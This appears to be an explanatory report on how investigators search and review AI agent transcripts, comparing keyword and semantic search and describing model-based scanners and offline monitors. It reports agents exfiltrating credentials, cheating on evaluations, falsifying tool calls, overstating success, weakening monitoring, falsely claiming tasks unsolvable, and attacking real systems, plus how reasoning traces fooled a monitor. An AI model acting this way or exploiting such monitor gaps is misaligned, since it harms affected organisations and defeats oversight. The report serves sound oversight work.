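Indexing larger units gives higher recall in tests. *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that indexed the same conversations in units of different sizes, with the number of results held fixed. Recall was 52% when each unit was a single turn, 64% with two turns and 89% with whole sessions. But a session counted as relevant if any of its turns was relevant, and in the relevant sessions that the search found, only 5% of the turns on average were relevant themselves. The sessions averaged about 22 turns, so a reader would have to go through roughly that many to find one useful turn, and agent sessions can be far longer.

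Large units also cause a technical problem for semantic search, because embedding models cut off long inputs. When Xue and colleagues embedded whole files from one software project, the results were worse than BM25's. When they split the files into pieces of about 1,000 characters and gave each file the score of its best piece, semantic search did better than BM25 on the same pieces. Embedding short windows of steps and ranking each agent session by its best window should work the same way, so that hundreds of ordinary steps can't hide a single unusual one.

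Some systems index only the beginning of a run. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes one that makes a single vector for each task from the task's instructions and the start of the agent's first observation. An agent can reasonably use these vectors to find past runs of similar tasks. But they leave out the agent's later actions, so an investigator couldn't use them to find runs in which an agent leaked a password at step 40. Anyone using an index that someone else built needs to know which text went into it.

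One compromise is to divide a session wherever its subject changes. *EnSIMem* (2026), which describes another agent memory, does this because single turns lose the context that explains a word like "it", while whole sessions bring in unrelated material. An investigator can also search small units and then read the text around each match. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to combine the answers of several agents. In it, a model searches a run for the steps that best match some keywords, then opens the full text of any range of steps it chooses. *MemFit* instead searches summaries to find the right stretch of a conversation, then takes the answer from the original turns.

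The survey of agent memory recommends indexing in several unit sizes at once, but *Back to Basics* (2026) argues that this adds redundancy, which matters when the results have to fit into a model's limited input. For an investigator, finding something that one unit size would have missed is worth seeing some duplicates.

### Merging two rankings

Keyword and semantic search often find different relevant texts, so many systems run both. The Insights Generator, a tool for diagnosing failures in agent runs (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026), gives its own agents a combined keyword and semantic search over the transcripts. Xue and colleagues found that none of the methods they tried could predict which kind of search would do better on a given query, and that a fixed combination of the two beat either one alone.

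The two sets of scores aren't comparable. A BM25 score might be 14, while a cosine similarity is never above 1. Reciprocal rank fusion gets round this by using only the positions in each list. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009) proposed it in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*:

fused score = sum over the rankings of 1 ÷ (60 + rank)

Suppose the investigator searches for config/prod.env. A record containing that exact path ranks first in a keyword search but only 40th in a search by meaning. Another record, about settings files in general, ranks fifth in both.

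| Record | Rank by words | Rank by meaning | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 40 | 1/61 + 1/100 = 0.0264 |
| General match | 5 | 5 | 1/65 + 1/65 = 0.0308 |

The general match ranks above the exact one because the constant 60 makes first place worth only slightly more than fifth. Without it, the exact match would score 1.025 and the general match 0.4. Cormack and colleagues chose 60 in a pilot study and found that the precise value mattered little. They included the constant to keep one unusual ranking from dominating the others and to give lower positions some weight. That is sensible when a record that only one method ranks highly is probably a mistake, but when the query is the exact name of a leaked file, such a record may be the best evidence in the log.

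The effect is stronger when a system cuts off each list before merging them. If the exact match is missing from the semantic list, it scores 1/61, or 0.0164. A record in 60th place on both lists scores 0.0167 and ranks above it. An investigator should therefore run exact queries separately and read the top of each list as well as the merged one.

### Similar actions in different words

Two sessions can use the same words while the agent does different things in them. Suppose the investigator compares session 2 with two more sessions from the same project.

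| Step | Session 2 (known) | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shell: "cat config/*.env" | Read file: docs/credentials-plan.md | Shell: "head deploy/keys.yaml" |
| 2 | Read file: docs/credentials-plan.md | Edit file: adds "never run cat config/*.env" | Read file: notes/rota.txt |
| 3 | Web request: sends data to an outside address | Shell: runs a spelling checker | Web request: uploads a file to an outside site |

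Session 4 contains the same command and document name as session 2, so BM25 would rank it highly, but the agent was only writing a warning. Session 5 shares almost no distinctive words with session 2, but in both, the agent displayed a file of secrets and then sent something out. Semantic search might find session 5, since "keys" and "uploads" are related to passwords and sending, but it might rank session 4 higher.

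Comparing the sequence of tools separates them. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Yagubyan (2026) uses it in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* to score a pair of runs:

similarity = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer sequence

Sessions 2 and 5 both have the sequence shell, read, web request, so their edit distance is 0 and their similarity is 1. Turning session 2's sequence into session 4's takes three edits, which gives a similarity of 0.

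Yagubyan had six models do 19 tasks ten times each. When a model repeated a task, the tool sequences had an average similarity of 0.87, but the arguments overlapped by 0.69, and fewer than 5% of the final answers were word-for-word the same. An agent that repeats an operation is therefore more likely to reuse the same sequence of tools than the same wording. The tasks were short, usually two or three tool calls, and the tools were simulated, so long runs on real systems probably vary more.

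Edit distance works badly when the suspicious part is a small piece of a long session. If a session of 200 calls contains the three-step sequence exactly, turning one into the other takes 197 edits, and the similarity is only 0.015. The investigator can instead slide a three-step window along the session and take the best match. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) also compares runs by how often each type of action occurs, which pairs of consecutive actions appear, and whether the first action is the same. The pairs are useful for finding short patterns, but the frequencies don't record order.

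Sequences of tool names can also match when the operations are unrelated. An agent that runs the tests, reads a manual and downloads a library can produce the same sequence of shell, read, web request. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem in comparing the habits of different models. Every model that cancels a flight has to call the cancellation tool, so that call isn't evidence of a habit. The study therefore counts only optional tools, which some successful runs used and others didn't. An investigator could similarly give less weight to steps that appear in nearly every session, as BM25 does with common words. The study also found a correlation of only 0.49 between similarity of wording and similarity of action across models.

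### Comparing what the data passed through

A list of the tools used in a run doesn't show whether data from one step went into the next. *AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that reconstructs these links from an ordinary log and uses them to compare runs.

AgentTrails first turns each run into a graph with two kinds of nodes, tool calls and the files or values they use and produce. It adds a link when a later call names something an earlier call produced. In session 3, for example, r7 creates tmp/a.txt and r8 reads it, so the graph would connect them through that file. Weaker clues, such as a value that appears in one result and a later argument, only suggest possible links. A language model can propose changes based on these clues, but the software accepts only those that are consistent with the order of events and keeps them distinct from the exact links.

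To compare runs, AgentTrails describes each tool call by its tool name, the structure of its inputs and outputs, its neighbours in the graph, the original sources of its data, and keywords. It scores two calls on each feature from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average. Suppose two calls use differently named tools and score 0 for the name, 1 for inputs and outputs, 0.8 for neighbours, 1 for sources and 0.2 for keywords. With equal weights, their similarity is 0.6, whereas comparing tool names alone would give 0.

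AgentTrails then groups similar calls and merges the runs into one graph, which shows how many runs include each step and each link. Steps that many runs share form the usual workflow, and a step that appears in only one run stands out. An investigator could use the graph to look for a known pattern, or to look for unusual runs without knowing in advance how they differ from the rest.

The method is still at an early stage. Wu and colleagues had annotated the correct links in only ten runs, 234 links in all, and had not finished the evaluation. They had not tuned the weights systematically or tested AgentTrails on very long runs or large collections. An investigator with millions of transcripts would first need a search that uses less computation to choose a few dozen runs.

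The graph also depends on what the log contains. If the upload in session 5 names deploy/keys.yaml, AgentTrails can connect the file of secrets to the outside site. It can't make that connection for session 2, because r6 doesn't identify the data the agent sent. The two graphs would then differ at the most important step, even if the agent had done the same thing both times.

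## When does similarity search mislead an investigator?

Semantic search can find a related operation that shares no words with the query, but it can also give a low rank to a record that contains the exact path the investigator typed. These misses are hard to notice because the top results usually look relevant.

The three studies below compared semantic search with keyword search on chat histories, agent runs and source code. None measured what share of the relevant records in an audit log each method found, so they are only indirect evidence about incident investigation.

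### Chat histories, agent runs and code

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 116 questions about long conversations, using ten pairings of a model with a harness, the software that runs the model and its tools. The agents searched either with vectors or with grep, which returns text matching a pattern. When the harness put the search results straight into the model's input, agents in all ten pairings answered more questions correctly with grep. The widest gap was 86.2% with grep to 62.9% with vectors, and the narrowest was 76.7% to 75.0%.

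When the harness wrote the results to a file that the agent had to open, vector search beat grep in five of the ten pairings. The grep score for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex fell from 93.1% to 55.2%, although only the way the agent received the results had changed. The comparison therefore partly measures how well an agent handles files.

A second experiment by Sen and colleagues also weakens the evidence for grep, which had won every pairing in the first. The second experiment varied the amount of unrelated conversation. Its largest setting used the full conversation histories, as the first experiment had, but vector search won five of the nine pairings. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 76.7% with grep in the first experiment and 94.0% in the second, a difference too large to put down to chance. Many of the questions asked for an exact date, number or preference, which resembles looking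 for a known file name. But answering such a question may take only one good passage, not every relevant record.

Lee and colleagues worked with agent transcripts, which are much closer to audit logs, and gave their system eight runs of each task to combine. They tried three ways of ranking the steps in a run: BM25, embeddings, and ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share. The table gives the average score of the final answers across six benchmarks.

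| Model | ROUGE-L | BM25 | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 47.9 | 47.4 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 55.8 | 54.9 | 55.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57.3 | 57.9 | 57.9 |

The differences are small, and no method is best for all three models. But similar final scores don't show that the three methods found the same steps, because a model that missed a step in one search could try other keywords, read the run directly or rely on one of the other seven runs. Each search also covered only a single run, so the scores don't show that the methods would do equally well on a million records.

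The code-search study by Xue and colleagues scored search rankings from 0 to 1, giving more credit for relevant files near the top. On edited descriptions of software faults, semantic search beat BM25 keyword search by 0.121 when both searched 1,000-character pieces. The lead fell to 0.034 when BM25 searched whole files, which suits it better. Much of semantic search's apparent advantage therefore came from a poor setup for keyword search.

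Adding BM25 to the embeddings raised the score from 0.550 to 0.609 on Xue and colleagues' 604 development queries, and from 0.533 to 0.551 on 539 held-out queries. They also sorted the development queries by the rarest word each shared with the right file. Semantic search beat whole-file BM25 by 0.125 in the quarter of queries where that word was most common, and trailed by 0.046 in the quarter where it was rarest.

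Of these results, the last probably applies best to agent logs, which are full of commands and paths. Keyword search will probably do better when an investigator knows an unusual file name, and similarity search when the investigator has only a general description. This pattern holds for groups of queries but is weak for any single query. The projects were also small, with at most 2,752 files each, and no query had more than three relevant files.

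### Similar paths and long records

The commands "cat config/prod.env" and "cat config/test.env" both print a settings file, so their vectors will probably be very close, even though only the first command exposes the live passwords. A search for the first path may therefore rank records about the test settings above some records about the live settings.

Rewording the query may not help, because the new wording often has nearly the same vector. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a model rephrased its query, but a combined keyword and semantic search kept returning entries with similar names. A model that could write exact conditions corrected the search by requiring particular words. In the log example, an investigator can require "prod".

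Long records cause a different problem. Many embedding models build a text's vector by pooling (combining) the vectors of its parts, often by averaging them. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) proves that the more the parts differ in meaning, the further the pooled vector moves from each part's vector.

Similarity search can miss one important line in a long record. Suppose a tool call returns ten lines. Nine contain test results and have the vector (1, 0), and one contains a password and has the vector (0, 1). If the whole record is represented by the average of these vectors, (0.9, 0.1), a query about passwords with the vector (0, 1) has a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with the record, but 1 with the password line alone. Splitting long results into short pieces before embedding them reduces this problem.

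### Things the agent did not do

"I did not delete the backup" and "I deleted the backup" have opposite meanings but the same subject and nearly the same words, so an embedding model may give them similar vectors. A search for "agent deleted a backup" could then rank the denial above "rm -r backups/", the command an agent would run to delete the folder. BM25 has the same weakness because "not" is so common that it adds almost nothing to a score.

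Similarity search can mislead an investigator by returning text about actions the agent never took. Agent logs contain many such statements, because models write plans they later drop, warn users about dangerous commands and explain why they refused a request. An investigator can avoid most of these by searching the commands and their results separately from the model's text. The results show whether a command worked, since an attempt to delete a folder, for example, may have failed.

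Searching for "did not delete" doesn't confirm that an agent left a file alone, because agents rarely record what they didn't do and a written denial may be false.

### Routine records that fill the list

Suppose a scheduled agent checks every five minutes that config/prod.env exists. It produces 288 nearly identical records a day, or 8,640 in 30 days. If their vectors are all slightly closer to the query than the vector of r4, which records the agent printing the passwords, r4 will rank below all 8,640. An investigator who reads the first fifty results will see only these harmless checks and miss r4.

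*Beyond Top-K* (Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika, 2026) examines similar crowding in a 780-page government financial report made up mostly of tables. The report contains 58,791 numbers but only 15,960 different ones, many of them in similar rows. A model given the eight top-ranked passages for each of 51 questions answered 15.7% correctly when semantic search chose the passages and 51.0% when BM25 did. On the 24 questions that asked for a single printed figure, the model got three right with semantic search and fifteen with BM25.

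Tuning the semantic search, mainly by returning sixteen passages instead of eight, raised its score to 35.3%. Tamang and colleagues wrote the questions to test their own rival system, and they acknowledge adding some in areas where they knew semantic search was weak. The exact scores are therefore a poor guide to performance on other collections, but routine log records are at least as repetitive as rows in a table.

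Crowding also gets worse as a collection grows. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites earlier research in which adding texts increased false matches faster in semantic search with short vectors than in keyword search.

An investigator can strip the times and session numbers from the records, group the records that are then identical, and search one from each group. The 8,640 checks then take up one place in the results. The investigator still needs to keep the times and users for each group, because a routine command may be important if someone ran it at 3 a.m. from an unfamiliar account.

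### Filters that discard the matches

Investigators often want to search by meaning within one session or one day. Some systems first find the records nearest to the query in the whole log, then discard those from outside that session or day. Suppose a system retrieves the 100 nearest records from a log of a million, and the session has 200 records. If the session's records are no closer to the query than average, the expected number left is 100 × 200 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.02. The investigator will probably see an empty list, even if several of the session's records are relevant.

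Applying the filter during the search can also miss matching records in an approximate index, where the search follows stored links from one vector to another. If the search can visit only records from the chosen session, those records may have too few links between them for it to reach them all. If it can also pass through other records, it may hit its limit before it finds many that match.

If a filter alone matches 200 records but a filtered search for the nearest 100 returns only seven, the system has dropped some. An investigator can avoid this by applying the filter first, as an exact query, and then comparing the search vector with each of the 200 matching records.

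### Results when nothing relevant exists

Without a strict filter, semantic search always returns something, even when the logs contain nothing relevant, and a reader may mistake the top result for evidence.

Zeng and colleagues tested this by having language models answer questions from search results. They removed the passages that contained the answers from three collections and then asked 400 questions about each. With combined keyword and semantic search, the model correctly declined to answer 76.7% of the time and gave a wrong, unsupported answer 12.8% of the time. With a search that used exact conditions and ranked the matches by BM25, the figures were 82.8% and 8.3%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that repeated failures of an exact search are a clearer sign that the evidence is missing, whereas the combined search keeps returning related passages.

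Tamang and colleagues included five questions that their financial report couldn't answer. The model answered four of them anyway with semantic search and two with BM25, a keyword search method. Five questions are too few to rank the methods, but they show that keyword search doesn't prevent unsupported answers either.

A minimum similarity score helps only if the investigator knows what an irrelevant record would score. In a log of similar shell commands, almost any command may score highly against any other. The investigator can check for this by searching for an incident that certainly didn't happen, such as a leak of a file with an invented name. If the best results of the real search score no higher than the results for the invented incident, their scores aren't evidence that they are relevant.

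### How much one vector can represent

Better embedding models should reduce some of these errors. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked whether all models that give each text a single vector share an unavoidable limit.

They imagined a collection of n records in which, for every possible set of k records, some query returns exactly that set. They also required a safety gap, so that every record in the set scores at least 2γ more than every record outside it. If all vectors have length 1 and contain d numbers, this is possible only if

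C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k records.

The proof starts from the fact that each set needs its own query vector. Of any two sets, each contains a record that the other lacks. One query must score the first record higher by at least 2γ, and the other must score the second higher by at least 2γ, so the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes shows that there can be at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ of them.

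With a million records, sets of ten and a gap of 0.2, each vector needs at least 52 numbers, which is easy to provide. With ten million records and sets of 1,000, it needs at least 4,257, slightly more than the roughly 4,096 in the largest embeddings that researchers use.

Later work makes the second figure less alarming. *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (2026) shows that, if no gap is required, the length of vector needed depends on k and not on the size of the collection. Vectors of 2k numbers are enough, so 20 numbers would do for sets of ten in a log of any size, although the differences in score could be tiny. The same paper shows that in a large collection the gap can't be much more than 1/√k, however long the vectors are. A gap of 0.2 is therefore impossible for sets larger than about 25, so the figure of 4,257 comes from a requirement that no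 vector could meet.

*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) also finds that vector length is rarely the obstacle, since the length needed for the best possible gap grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size. An investigator also doesn't need every possible set of records, only the sets that answer a few sensible questions. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem can't be used to predict which questions will fail.

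### A simple test that embedding models failed

Weller and colleagues also built a test set called LIMIT. It contains 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing fewer than 50 things the person likes. Each of the 1,000 queries is a search for the people who like a particular thing, and exactly two profiles match. The matches all come from the same 46 profiles, and the queries cover almost every possible pair of them. This is rather like searching for one file in log records that each list dozens of files.

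The embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the relevant profiles into their first 100 results, while BM25 was nearly perfect. In a smaller version with only 46 profiles, the best embedding model put less than 60% of the relevant ones in its top two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that was given all 46 profiles, answered all 1,000 queries correctly.

The theorem doesn't explain these failures, because real models failed even with vectors far longer than the 46 profiles required. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers, 12 numbers per vector were enough. *Latent Terms* (2026), which reproduced the main results, describes the test as one where the many unrelated items in a profile crowd out the one that matters.

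Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, traced much of the difficulty to the query. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the known answers to calculate a good query vector for each question. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these vectors could find at least 95% of the relevant documents. The vectors that real models produced from the questions rarely found more than 50% and often found less than 25%.

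Extra training didn't solve the problem. One embedding model learned its LIMIT training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the relevant profiles for new queries. Wikum and colleagues note that a different training method might do better. For now, an investigator's typed question may miss a record even if the record's vector holds enough information for it to be found. Investigators can't use the better query vectors because calculating them requires knowing the answers.

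A multi-vector model, which keeps a separate vector for each word or part of a word, found 99.8% of the relevant profiles for new LIMIT queries after training. It can match "prod" in the query directly with "prod" in a record, but it has to store many more vectors. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) points out that Weller and colleagues had left open whether one long vector could replace several short ones. Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, construct collections in which single vectors have to be exponentially long to rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one, while sets of vectors stay a manageable size. Single vectors therefore have limits, even though vector length didn't cause the models' failures on LIMIT.

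### When semantic search is worth using

Keyword search works poorly when the investigator doesn't know the words the logs use. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small LIMIT profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", the score of BM25, a keyword search method, fell by more than 89%. One leading embedding model's score fell by 38.9%, and BM25 ended up behind most of the embedding models.

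At the start of an investigation, investigators often don't know which words to search for. They may know that passwords leaked, but not whether they appear in the logs as secrets, tokens, keys or credentials. Semantic search is a good way to find a first example. The investigator can then use the commands, paths and terms from that example in exact queries. Poor recall does less harm at this stage, because one relevant record may be enough to start from.

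A language model can also predict the missing words. Xue and colleagues used one to generate likely function names, file names and error terms for each query, and added them to the search. This raised BM25's score by 0.11 to 0.19, and BM25 then scored higher than semantic search on the original query in all four sets of Python queries. The projects were public, so the model may have been trained on their code. The gain could be smaller for a company's private scripts, which would be less familiar to the model.

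An investigator can also use vectors to group similar sessions in a log. They could divide 10,000 sessions into 50 groups, for example, and read a few from each to quickly learn what kinds of work the agents did. But like random sampling, this will probably miss a one-off incident.

### Why it cannot show that something never happened

Suppose an investigator searches by meaning for agents that sent passwords to an outside address and finds none in the 200 nearest records. A relevant record may still rank lower, as in any ranked list. Record r6 doesn't show what data the agent sent, so it could easily rank 201st or 20,000th.

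Repeating a similarity search in different words adds less assurance than it seems to, because the results overlap. *With Argus Eyes* reports that widely used embedding models have blind spots for particular people, places and things, so every wording of a query about one of them may fail.

*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes hidden documents that can't be the nearest match to any query vector. This can happen when a system ranks records by the raw dot product of the vectors. With cosine similarity, a record is always the nearest match to its own vector, tied with any duplicates, but an investigator who has never seen the record can't search with that vector.

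To support a finding that an agent didn't do something, the investigator needs an exact search condition that any instance of the action would meet. If the question is whether the agent sent data to an outside address, the search could return every request to such an address, provided the log captures them all. If there are 340 requests, the investigator can read them all and check what each one sent. Semantic search can still rank the most suspicious requests first, since a bad ranking may delay the investigator but won't remove any records from the review.

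## What does a language model add by reading the logs, and how does it err?

A search on fields or words cannot determine whether an agent exceeded its task. In session 2 of the eight-record log, the agent printed the settings files, read a planning document about credentials and sent data to an outside address. All three actions might have been part of the job if the user had asked it to move the project to a new hosting provider, but only reading the document would have been if the user had asked it to correct the document's spelling. The records are identical in both cases, so someone has to read the instructions and compare them with the actions. A language model can do this for far more transcripts than people can, as Claude did for the 9.2 million that Anthropic's first scan had flagged.

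Even a simple behaviour such as refusal is hard to find by keyword, because models phrase refusals in many ways. Dubois and colleagues suspected that refusals explained some unexpectedly low scores on hacking exercises. They searched the models' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found a few cases. When they read transcripts themselves, they also found clear refusals that contained no obvious keyword.

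A reviewer who misses such behaviour can misread a result. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 runs by agents based on nine models, many with transcripts as long as a novel. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts. Several others gave up on difficult tasks, and about 30% of their messages stated in some form that the task was unsolvable with the information provided. All of these count as failures in the pass rate, although an agent that refuses may be able to do the task.

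### Building a scanner

The investigator first chooses what the model will read. Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs in their example, which makes sense for comparing scores, but someone investigating an incident should keep them. At OpenAI, METR found an agent whose transcript ended about 22 seconds after it falsified a tool call, probably because the attempt had crashed something the agent was running on. An exact query can narrow the collection, for instance to sessions in which the agent sent data out, but the model won't read any session the query excludes.

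Long transcripts need to be split. If the cut falls between r4 and r6, neither piece shows the agent both printing passwords and then sending data out. Overlapping pieces help when the two actions are close together. Each piece should also include the user's instructions, since the model can't judge whether an action exceeded a task it hasn't seen. Some questions need the whole transcript. For example, Dubois and colleagues didn't split theirs because an agent may refuse at first and comply later.

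Next comes the written criterion, often called a rubric. For the example log, it might read:

- Flag the session if the agent read, copied or sent out the contents of a settings file and the user's task didn't require it.
- Don't flag the project's own tests or deployment script for opening such a file.
- Don't flag text that only mentions such a file.
- If the user's instructions are missing, answer "cannot tell".

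A vaguer question, such as "Did the agent misuse any files?", leaves the model to decide whether r3 counts, and it may decide differently in the next session. Logs like Elastic's leave out prompts, so without a "cannot tell" answer, the model has to guess what the user wanted.

Dubois and colleagues advise having the model explain its reading before it gives a verdict, and cite the passages it relies on. They found that models sometimes report content that clearly isn't in the transcript, and that requiring citations reduces this. A short program can check that each quoted passage appears in the cited record, but a person still has to read the important ones to judge whether they support the verdict.

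People then label a selection of transcripts, ideally without seeing the scanner's answers. The selection has to include transcripts the scanner didn't flag, so that people can find cases it missed. One careful person can label something objective, such as whether a command succeeded, but a judgement such as "harmful" needs several people because they will often disagree.

Finally, the investigator revises the criterion and tests it again. On 400 labelled samples, the refusal scanner had an F measure of 0.998 for detecting whether the agent refused, and it chose the right one of four categories 99% of the time. While reviewing these results, Dubois and colleagues noticed that some agents had abandoned the task by claiming it was unsolvable, and they added this to their definition of an indirect refusal. A scanner can therefore match its labels almost perfectly even when both rely on an incomplete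 definition. The behaviour tested was also fairly clear-cut, and a single researcher labelled the samples. A different scanning model would need a new test because it may apply the same criterion differently.

### Finding cheating in old evaluations

In late 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) described how it had used language models to search its past evaluations for cheating. It had too many transcripts for people to read them all.

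In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three different models reviewed each transcript against a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what did and did not count. The models could report new ways to cheat under an "other" category. For each detection, a model gave a reason, the relevant message numbers and a confidence score from 1 to 10. CAISI averaged the scores and reported detections with an average of at least 5.

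The cheating included looking up answers to hacking exercises online and taking down a server with a generic attack when the task was to exploit a particular flaw. In response, CAISI removed internet access from its coding evaluations, limited it in its hacking evaluations and rewrote its rules for the agents.

The reviewers needed information that the transcripts didn't contain. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, they had trouble telling whether an agent had solved its task, so CAISI gave them the original score. They also mistook legitimate solutions for cheating until CAISI supplied the intended solutions. Clearer rules for the agents also reduced false alarms, because they gave the reviewers a definite standard to compare the agents' actions with. CAISI gives no precision or recall figures for these changes.

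CAISI first had its reviewers deliberately flag too much, such as every internet search, then read the results and narrowed the criterion. The same order suits incident work, where a missed case does more harm than a false alarm.

### Three tools

Inspect Scout is open-source software for running scanners over many transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute built it with the company Meridian Labs, according to the institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. CAISI says in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it contributed to the design. The user writes a question, and a model answers it for each transcript, with links to the messages it relied on. Scout can also search for text patterns and compare a scanner's answers with human labels. It accepts transcripts from several sources, including Claude Code.

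Small programming choices can make such a scan miss things. An example custom scanner in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* documentation counts a reply as a detection only if its first word is "yes". If the model writes "The agent did..." or puts asterisks around "Yes" to make it bold, the program records a "no". Scout's ready-made scanner avoids this by requiring a fixed answer format. Scout also lets the user complete a scan while ignoring transcripts that caused errors, and an investigator should count those as unread.

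Originally, a user of Transluce's Docent described a behaviour, a model looked for it in each agent run, and the software grouped the results. Transluce no longer recommends this as the main way to use Docent and now favours analysis plans, which alternate database queries with readings by a model.

For the example log, a query could select every session with a request to an outside address. A model would then read each of those sessions and answer whether the task required the request. Another query could count the answers by user, and the model could finally group the unexplained requests by type. Docent calls the model once for each row that a query returns, so 100 rows lead to 100 calls. If the user revises the plan and runs it again, Docent repeats only the steps that changed.

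The plan helps an investigator by showing which transcripts the model read. But Transluce warns that each step can cite only what it received directly. A final summary built from earlier summaries can't cite the original transcripts, so someone checking a claim has to trace it back through the plan.

Manglik and colleagues' Insights Generator is for users who don't yet know what to ask. Its "scouts" read a sample of transcripts and propose patterns. "Investigators" then each test one pattern against every transcript and label the pattern confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. Confirmed patterns go into the report with their frequency and a list of the transcripts involved. In one representative finding, an agent used Python to help answer exam questions, and in 94 of its 112 wrong answers the code ran without errors but used the wrong mathematical model.

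Manglik and colleagues tested whether such reports help engineers improve an agent. Six engineers who received an Insights Generator report raised a spreadsheet agent's average success rate from 27.0% to 57.4%. Six others who received a report from a simpler team of agents reached 43.2%. On longer professional tasks, the difference was only about two percentage points, which could be due to chance. Twelve experts gave individual findings from the two systems nearly equal scores, but hardly agreed with one another.

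| Tool | Suited to | What decides which transcripts the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect Scout | One written question about every transcript | The user's selection |
| Docent | Questions that combine counting with judgement | Queries the user can inspect |
| Insights Generator | Patterns nobody has thought of | A sample for the scouts, then the whole collection for each test |

Of the three, the Insights Generator is the least suited to finding a one-off incident, because the scouts' sample will probably miss it. The method's second half is more useful, because an investigator who already has a suspicion can test it against every transcript.

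### What the accuracy figures leave out

A scanner can have respectable recall and still be unable to tell faulty runs from correct ones. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) copied correct runs of a simulated customer-support agent and inserted one fault into each copy. A fairly small language model saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It flagged the correct runs just as often, because their requests and replies were identical to those in the faulty runs.

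When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of those four types and none of 100 correct runs. Testing a scanner only on known incidents would miss the first problem, so the test also needs comparable runs in which nothing went wrong.

Accuracy also varies with the question. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared the verdicts of three language models with the majority label from three people on each of 200 samples from coding agents. The models agreed well with people on which files an agent had read and whether it had damaged its working environment. They struggled to judge whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log and assessing the combined result. Judging whether an agent exceeded its task is much more like judging whether it followed instructions.

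An investigator also can't rely on somebody else's accuracy figure. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a model's error rates can depend on the transcripts it reads, so they don't generally carry over from one agent to another. A scanner that works on short hacking exercises needs to be tested again before anyone uses it on a company's office assistants.

Running the same model several times may not help much. *Catching One in Five* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 and Claude found very few of the real errors in model responses, and repeated attempts by the same model didn't find more. Those models are now old, but a model that misunderstands a criterion can still misunderstand it every time. CAISI's use of three different models is a better safeguard, and the transcripts they disagree on are a good place to look for unclear rules.

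Model verdicts can still give a rough picture of a large collection. In Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, models reviewed 8,600 real transcripts from coding agents. In the public transcripts, they flagged severe cases of agents overstating their success in 1.8% and weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%. In Transluce's own transcripts, the figures were 0.1% and 0.0%. All these rates are based on the models' verdicts, so they include any mistakes the models made.

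### Reading with and without the agent's reasoning

An agent's chain of thought can mislead a model that reviews its transcript. Anthropic found this when it tested whether one of its offline monitors, which review transcripts after the fact, would have caught the company's own incidents. In this monitor, Claude Opus 4.8 follows written instructions to review the transcripts, and a second stage filters what it flags. Anthropic designed the monitor mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also unusually reckless actions.

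| Incident | With the chain of thought | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | About 1% of actions flagged; incident probably missed | About 50% of actions flagged |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | No figure given |
| Internal research model breaks into other systems | Incident flagged | Incident probably missed |

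Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly included the claim that the model was in a simulation, which led the monitor to treat its actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about half the actions.

Another Anthropic test suggests how strong this effect can be. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated what it saw as real in only 1% of actions. People can make the same mistake. In its July report, Anthropic accepted that Claude believed its targets were simulated, but in September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on Claude's own statements.

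The internal research model's chain of thought had the opposite effect. The model eventually noticed in its reasoning that it was harming a real organisation, and the monitor flagged this. The monitor didn't flag any of the user's messages, tool calls or results, and Anthropic suggests that the harm may be hard to detect from those alone. An investigator who had removed the reasoning from every transcript would probably have found the Mythos 5 incident but missed this one.

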